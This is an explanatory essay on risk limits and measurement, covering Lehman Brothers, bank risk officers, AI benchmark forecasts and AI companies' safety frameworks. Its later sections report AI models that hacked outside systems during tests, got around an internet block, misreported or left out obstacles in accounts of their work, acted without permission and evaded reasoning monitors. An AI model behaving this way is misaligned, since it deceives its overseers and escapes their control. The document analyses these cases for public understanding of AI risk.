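Bank managers should find it harder to dismiss a risk figure as someone else's bad statistics, because their own staff calculate it. One common figure is value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day 95% value at risk is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that on about 1 trading day in 20. The figure does not show how much more the bank could lose on those days.

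Banks set limits on figures like this so that traders and executives know when to stop. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, had several such limits when it went bankrupt in September 2008. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had failed. In his 2010 report, he found that Lehman had "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", according to CNNMoney (2010).

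One limit covered what Lehman called its risk appetite, an estimate of how much it could lose without endangering staff pay or shareholders' returns. Financial Training Partners' *Lehman's worst offense* reproduces a chart from the report showing that the bank exceeded this limit in the last two quarters of 2007. Lehman raised the limit in the first quarter of 2008.

According to Courthouse News, Valukas told Congress that Lehman raised its risk limits in response to exceeding them. A bank can have a good reason to raise a limit, such as a doubling of its capital, which means it can afford to lose twice as much. But it should be able to show this before it exceeds the old limit. Lehman had exceeded its limits deliberately. International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits* reports Valukas's finding that the bank had consciously chosen to "double down" as the mortgage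 market weakened, hoping to profit from going against the trend. The executives may have understood the figures and thought the gamble worthwhile, in which case a more accurate risk estimate might not have stopped them.

Lehman also ran stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad scenario. It left out its riskiest property and private equity investments from these tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of bonds that would lose 5% in a crash and $20 billion of property that would lose 30%. The bank would lose $9 billion, but a test of only the bonds would show a loss of $3 billion. Careful directors who saw only that result could still approve far too much risk.

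After another investment bank, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised two test scenarios of its own, called "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both, and the New York Fed then developed a new set of assumptions, according to a passage by Valukas quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *A few words on Lehman* (2010). Courthouse News reports that Lehman failed three tests.

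New assumptions are reasonable if the old ones were too harsh, just as it was reasonable to study the mortality ratio. But officials also had to decide what to do if the failures were real. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said the Fed was not Lehman's supervisor. Lehman's supervisor was the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose chair, Mary Schapiro, conceded that it could have used its authority more.

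### Do stronger risk officers help?

Lehman is one bank, and people studied its limits because it failed. Other banks may have raised their limits and survived. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) avoids this problem by examining the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which did not include Lehman. It uses details of how each company organised its risk management to build an index of how strong and independent that risk management was.

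Companies that scored high in 2006, before the crisis, held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets. They also had a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. The journal version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), adds that they had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. It also covers 1995–2010 and again finds that stronger risk management went with a lower risk of extreme losses.

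It is hard to tell whether a powerful risk officer makes a bank more cautious, because a bank that is already cautious may both avoid risky mortgages and hire a powerful risk officer. A bank that plans to take large risks would not want to employ someone who will object. Risk officers could therefore look effective without having changed anything. But if banks strengthen risk management because they are about to take more risk, the comparison will make good risk officers look less useful than they are.

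Ellul and Yerramilli measure the index before the crisis, so losses in the crisis cannot have caused the score. They also compare each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a cautious tradition. They report that the result holds after a further correction for the way risk and risk controls can influence each other over time. But a cautious new chief executive could promote the risk officer one year and start selling off mortgages the next, and the sales would then follow the promotion even if the risk officer had nothing to do with them.

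A law that forces banks to strengthen risk management would give a cleaner test, because the banks would not have chosen to do it. The US passed such a law after the crisis, requiring larger banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. But *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that banks might comply while treating the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance". If the law had no effect, that could mean either that risk officers do not matter or that the officers it required had no power.

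In *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, Baugh, Ege and Yust find, using data from 2005 to 2017, that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls later took more risk and were more likely to have large losses. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's result but could have the same alternative explanation, since reckless managers might neglect both their controls and their lending standards.

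Even if strong risk officers reduce losses, they may do so by producing more accurate figures or blocking bad deals before the bank reaches a limit, rather than by getting executives to heed warnings. To find out, researchers would need to compare what banks with strong and weak risk officers did after exceeding a limit. A court-ordered investigation made that information public for Lehman.

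## AI benchmark scores: forecasts that fell short and reasons for doubt

Mid Staffordshire's board and its critics disagreed about what a death rate measures, and people who follow AI have a similar argument about test scores. Some doubt that a high score means the system can do much outside the test. Since early 2025, scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, but several doubts about what the scores mean have held up well.

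### How testers produce the numbers

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the share of tasks a model gets right. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of difficult maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, each with a known answer. A model that solves two in five of them scores 40%.

Benchmark scores are easy to extrapolate badly. When a score rises from 2% to 4% in three months, the odds of a correct answer roughly double. If the odds keep doubling at that pace, the score reaches 84% two years after the first measurement, while a linear extrapolation gives 18%.

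METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a different measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

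A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. It also reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

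METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. Doubling every four months would mean growth of eight times a year. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) sets out to explain. A year later, the horizon would be about 16 hours at the slower rate and about 39 hours, roughly a working week, at the faster one.

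METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the time horizons of recent models had reached about a working week and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The figures for the best models are also the least certain, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. Before the update, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which amounts to only about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

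### What forecasters expected

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He had made some of the forecasts himself as a member of the LEAP panel. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts’ forecasts were closer but still too slow.

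| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
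| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the people he was compared with, so their errors were larger than his. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

AI advanced faster in mathematics than most researchers expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. That result alone would not show that he was wrong, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, but his forecasts for the two benchmarks were also clearly too low.

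People who test AI for a living were surprised too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes software forecasts that felt much too conservative a month later. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, its team had not expected a substantial effect. The team estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

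Many of these misses share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so many of his forecasts were too low. He also admits to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as no bigger than one from 10% to 12%, an arithmetical mistake that resembles the exponential growth bias found in laboratory experiments.

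The errors were also much smaller for the economy than for test scores. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. A government that planned for little change in unemployment would so far have been right, even if it had badly underestimated benchmark progress.

### Forecasts that ran high

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. Events have also moved at only 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. But *AI 2027* predicted too little revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026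 may prove too high.

Applying time horizons to ordinary work leads to a larger overestimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks their own staff gave to AI. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for things like ambiguous requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

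Part of this gap exists because METR timed skilled people who were new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would shrink the gaps to about fourfold and threefold.

If the gap stays the same size, even a large one only delays progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, so an ability expected in January 2027 based on benchmarks would reach real work in mid-2028. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

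Agents are improving faster on longer tasks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research assignments without help. By October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. The slower improvement on short tasks and the faster improvement on long ones could both be real if agents still fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misunderstanding what the researcher wanted. Which trend matters depends on whether someone needs a dependable agent or can tolerate frequent failures.

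### Leaked questions and generous marking

If test questions and their answers leak into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Suppose a model has memorized the leaked answers to 30% of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score 58%, and the score alone won't show that it can solve only 40% of the questions that didn't leak. Companies may also train models on material that resembles a test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only with AI providers that do not retain the data.

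In 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that leaks or familiar question types explained much of AI's progress in mathematics. If so, AI would do much worse on problems nobody had solved, and Todd expected such a gap. But by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, whose answers could not have leaked because nobody had them. Leaks may still inflate particular scores, but they can't be the main reason for the progress.

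Faulty marking is another problem. Mercor (2026), a company that runs a benchmark of professional work, found in July that models were raising their scores by hedging. It changed the marking so that noncommittal answers no longer earned credit, and the same model stayed in first place but the rankings below it shifted. Epoch AI verified one of eight benchmarks, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). These findings give good grounds to distrust a single unfamiliar benchmark, but weaker grounds to distrust a rise that appears on many tests with different questions and markers.

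### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what people think it measures. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which stands for the same amount of heating at every temperature. A rise in score from 40% to 50% could be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 80% to 90%, depending on which questions the testers chose. If he is right, a doubled time horizon does not mean that ability has doubled, and a straight line on METR's graph is partly a product of the scale.

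His objection applies to claims about how fast AI is improving in general. It is weaker against claims that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. If a model breaks into a practice network that no earlier model could enter, the network's owner learns something useful without needing a scale of general ability.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The tasks behind the graph cannot support that conclusion by themselves, because they are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Its November update added tasks that need more judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's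 staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated recent attempts as borderline, whereas a year earlier the models had been clearly below the standard.

Most scores also don't show how consistent a model is. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly will be right three times in a row only 86% of the time, if each try is independent. Agents are much less consistent than that on everyday office and household tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that even the best agent succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks.

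Inconsistency is a good reason not to let a model pay bills unsupervised, but a poor reason to dismiss a measurement of danger, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt to break into a network has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance. Repetition helps less if the model fails the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of those near its horizon. Testers should therefore report how often a model succeeds at least once in many tries if they want to measure danger, and how often it succeeds every time if they want to measure dependability.

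### Scores as advertising

Companies choose which of their results to publicise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it announced a score 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and that the two models ran at different settings. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI selected its charts to make its models look cheap for their ability. Anthropic had at least as much to gain from good scores that month, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated its latest results as a boost before its public share sale.

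A buyer choosing between two models has reason to discount small leads that the seller announces. But a seller who picks favourable charts can more easily create a five-point lead than a rise from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath in nine months. Independent groups such as Epoch AI and METR have also recorded large gains. Companies publish some unflattering figures as well, such as OpenAI's data showing that its agents failed more than half of two-to-four-hour assignments.

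### From scores to finished work

To compare benchmark scores with performance at real work, Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It marked the results as it would mark an employee's. In October 2026 the leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, covers a second round with six recent models. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, met the standard for employees.

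The Remote Labor Index instead uses real freelance jobs, which had taken people 29 hours on average. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of jobs in October 2025. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), the record was 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. The doubters were right that there was a wide gap between test scores and paid work in 2025, but that gap was a poor predictor of the next year's results.

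Some tests of work probably make models look worse than they are. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* leads with the finding that the best model met every criterion on only 3% of a set of long office projects. If a project has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it will meet all 20 on only about 12% of projects. A client who can fix two small faults may be quite happy with the rest.

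Good work on individual tasks can also add little to finished output. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to release a piece of software, and the rest goes to things like testing and deciding what to build. If AI halves the coding time, each release takes 80% as long as before (0.6 + 0.4/2), which allows only 25% more releases.

If a company's programmers write twice as much code but the company releases little more software, the rest of the work may be holding it back, or much of the extra code may be worthless. If AI learns to do the rest of the work, output should jump in the first case but not in the second. Neither explanation helps much in judging the risk of misuse, because someone who wants a working piece of malicious software doesn't need to raise a company's output.

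### Telling doubt from discounting

A person who doubts a score can show good faith by saying in advance what result would change their mind. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in February 2026 when he tried to get AI to do his job. He chose specific tasks, including rebuilding the web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts a task as done only if he would want to use the result. The models failed every task, and he forecast that they would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

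*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) describes AI agents as close to human performance in forecasting. In 2025, its author had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind after AI agents drew level with skilled forecasters on one benchmark in 2026 and held half of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament that was still under way, though he noted that such tournaments were not strict head-to-head contests.

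Moving the goalposts means rejecting a test after AI passes it, for a reason that would have applied equally before. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months. Critics who mentioned those limits when the score was 2.5% can fairly mention them at 41.3%, but those who cited the 2.5% as proof that AI could not do real jobs, and raised the limits only after the score rose, are discounting the new result.

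Replacing an old test is often legitimate. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks because AI models could already complete nearly all the old ones, and it still counted the earlier results as progress. People who expect rapid progress should also have to say how their view can be tested. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that growth had not yet slowed.

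Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a doubter's estimate. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI can do useful research, and thinks it would pass a test 90% of the time if it had that ability and 30% of the time if it were merely good at tests. One pass should raise the 20% to 43%. Passes on two more independent tests of the same quality should raise it to 69% and then 87%. A person who still says 20% after all three is treating the tests as uninformative, and so should not count a failure against AI either.

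The doubter can reply that the three tests were not independent, because a computer marked all of them and models have learned to score well under such marking. If so, passing the second and third tests adds little evidence. But a doubter who argues this must also take notice of results marked by people, such as those for freelance jobs and Epoch's office tasks.

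## How companies and governments responded to measured AI dangers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have said in advance what they will do if tests reveal a dangerous ability, so we can compare what a company did after a worrying result with what it had promised. By contrast, officials had no agreed plan for what evidence should stop the swine flu vaccinations.

Anthropic published the first of these promises, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) describes its promises as if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people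 with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

OpenAI rates dangerous AI abilities as "High" or "Critical" under its framework. California, New York and the EU now require companies like OpenAI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the companies still set their own thresholds and run many of the tests themselves.

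### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required these stricter safeguards if a model reached the capability threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that it was far enough below. Staff had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had not yet been able to clear Opus 4.

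Under Anthropic's rule, an unclear result was a reason to act, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the joint would fail.

One safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block those that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. If a model takes up a terabyte and a thief can copy only 10 gigabytes a day without being noticed, stealing it takes 100 days.

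The safeguards used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors advertise looser ones (reprinted in Zvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These drawbacks are small compared with the danger. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year and a biological attack would cost $100 billion, they need only lower the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 2,000 to pay for themselves.

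But safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### Giving up the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer commits it to pausing on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger", which required the company to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the model was safe.

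Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. If model ability doubles every four months, the newest model at the end of a year-long trial has eight times the ability of the one tested.

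The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

An executive also told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Whether that is right depends on how competitors respond to a pause. If five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 7.8%, a worthwhile reduction when the loss is so large. But if the company that stops was the most careful, with a risk of only 1%, and its four rivals' risks rise from 2% to 2.5% each as they hurry to win its customers, the pause raises the total risk from 8.7%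 to 9.6%. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, but both run companies that would lose money by pausing.

In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that the policy change broke promises that many people had relied on. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". It does add some things, including a public risk report every three to six months and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

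Lehman Brothers also changed its limits, but only after exceeding them. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, which would be the right time to fix a badly designed rule. However, Amodei has since said that the company first had models as capable as Claude Mythos, its most powerful line, in February, the same month it changed the policy. This timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company fixed the rule before it mattered. It doesn't show that one caused the other, and the ambiguity over biology was older.

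Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by the end of May, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. Although a young field sometimes has to revise its thresholds, "below the threshold" in August may not mean what it meant in February when a company has changed its tests, models and thresholds in between.

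### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents, during a test, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause covered some training for a new model called Astra, and OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading company delaying a model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

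In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. A model meets that threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a well-defended web browser, and it produced an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

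Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

This release did not break OpenAI's promise, because the company's framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It is harder to judge whether they did. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, but a determined attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

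OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a task was too hard. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did, though even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software that other programs depend on. Both results could be right, because the tests put models in different situations. A customer who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have thought the new model was better behaved in general.

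On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. The problem was partly a trade-off for making the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks.

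This is the clearest case so far of a company giving up a planned release because of test results. OpenAI made the decision the day before its conference for software developers. But the results were not the only pressure on the company, and in a quieter month they might have led to a different decision. Earlier that month, Amodei had urged the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. On 20 September, an unreleased OpenAI model in training had got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped.

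In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was rated Critical for cybersecurity and was the company's first release rated High for AI self-improvement. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than lying about an action, so OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both models. Outsiders would need to see the pass mark to check whether it did.

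David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In a statement that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem was culture as well as rules. His account carries some weight because he knew the test results better than most people, but it is one person's view.

### What outside reviewers could check

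METR, which devised the time-horizon measure, has published several reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research (METR, 2026).

In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model might pursue its own aims in high-stakes work. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's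 methods would detect a higher risk.

The company and its reviewers both rated the risk low, but for different reasons. Safeguards can keep the risk low as models improve, but if it is low because the models are limited, the rating becomes harder to justify with each more capable model. A director who read only the rating would not know that it might soon be out of date.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic had based its rating partly on tests of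 how well models did research tasks, but models now scored too close to the maximum on the best of those tests for them to measure much more.

The early-warning threshold was meant to allow time to act while the danger was still small, and disputes over whether a model has crossed it use up that time. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

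These reviews also depend on what the company discloses. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had far more data for the November review, but Anthropic redacted much of the accompanying study of how fast its research was speeding up. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be true, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for some of its main findings.

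### Do ordinary releases teach people to ignore alarms?

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the usual way of publishing test results makes people less likely to act on later ones. He was writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, and no government then required a model to pass a test before release. Testers would report alarming results, such as signs that a model could scheme against its users, but they rarely recommended for or against release because they had little say in it. The company then released the model, and no disaster followed. Leicht expects opponents of regulation to respond to the next alarm by arguing that the same people worried about o1 and it did no harm.

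Companies can have a reason to publicise alarming test results, because a frightening ability also makes a product look powerful. Journalists like such results too, and Leicht points out that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time.

Leicht largely accepts that companies were right to release the early models, because the models had not reached the companies' thresholds. He thinks the results showed where the technology was heading, not serious present danger. He says the dramatic publicity was therefore overblown and gave people a reason to discount more serious results later. He proposes that each result come with a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and a statement of whether it concerns the current model or future ones.

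Testers who state a low risk lose little credibility when nothing happens, like the adviser who gives odds for a pandemic. If they say that each release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, 20 harmless releases should lower an undecided person's confidence in them only from 50% to 45%. If they had implied a 50% chance, five harmless releases would reduce it to 3%. When testers give only a vague warning, each reader can decide afterwards which of these claims the testers made.

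Companies have acted on several results since Leicht wrote. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 and later withheld a model from the public. OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another. The thresholds evidently had some effect, at least when a company could respond without falling behind its competitors for long. But OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating, "Critical", and began releasing it two days later. Someone who doesn't know about Astra's safeguards could easily conclude that the rating doesn't mean much.

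Nobody has measured whether officials or the public react less to each new result. But officials in Washington reacted strongly in the spring of 2026, after years of worrying results and ordinary releases, when they should have reacted weakly if they had simply become used to alarms.

### From hand-wringing to alarm

During 2025, more public evidence emerged that AI could help hackers. In November, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of a campaign against about 30 organisations. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to do some tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

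American officials talked more about building AI quickly than about its dangers. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Most of that year's test results came out later, so he can't have been dismissing those. The administration's AI plan, published in July as *Winning the Race*, told a government centre to test leading models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. Officials treated the danger as something to study while companies built as fast as they could.

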